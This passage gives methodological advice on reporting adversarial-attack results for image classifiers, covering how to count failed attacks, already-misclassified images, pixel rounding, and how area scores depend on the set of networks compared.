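A report that gives a curve or a median should explain how it counts failed attacks. If the attack found no adversarial example for an image, that image's distance should count as larger than any tested, since leaving the image out makes the network look weaker and the attack look better. The report should also state whether images the network already misclassified count as zero, and whether the perturbations still work after rounding to whole pixel levels. If it gives an area score, it should list the networks compared, because adding one very robust network lowers the scores of all the others, although their order stays the same.
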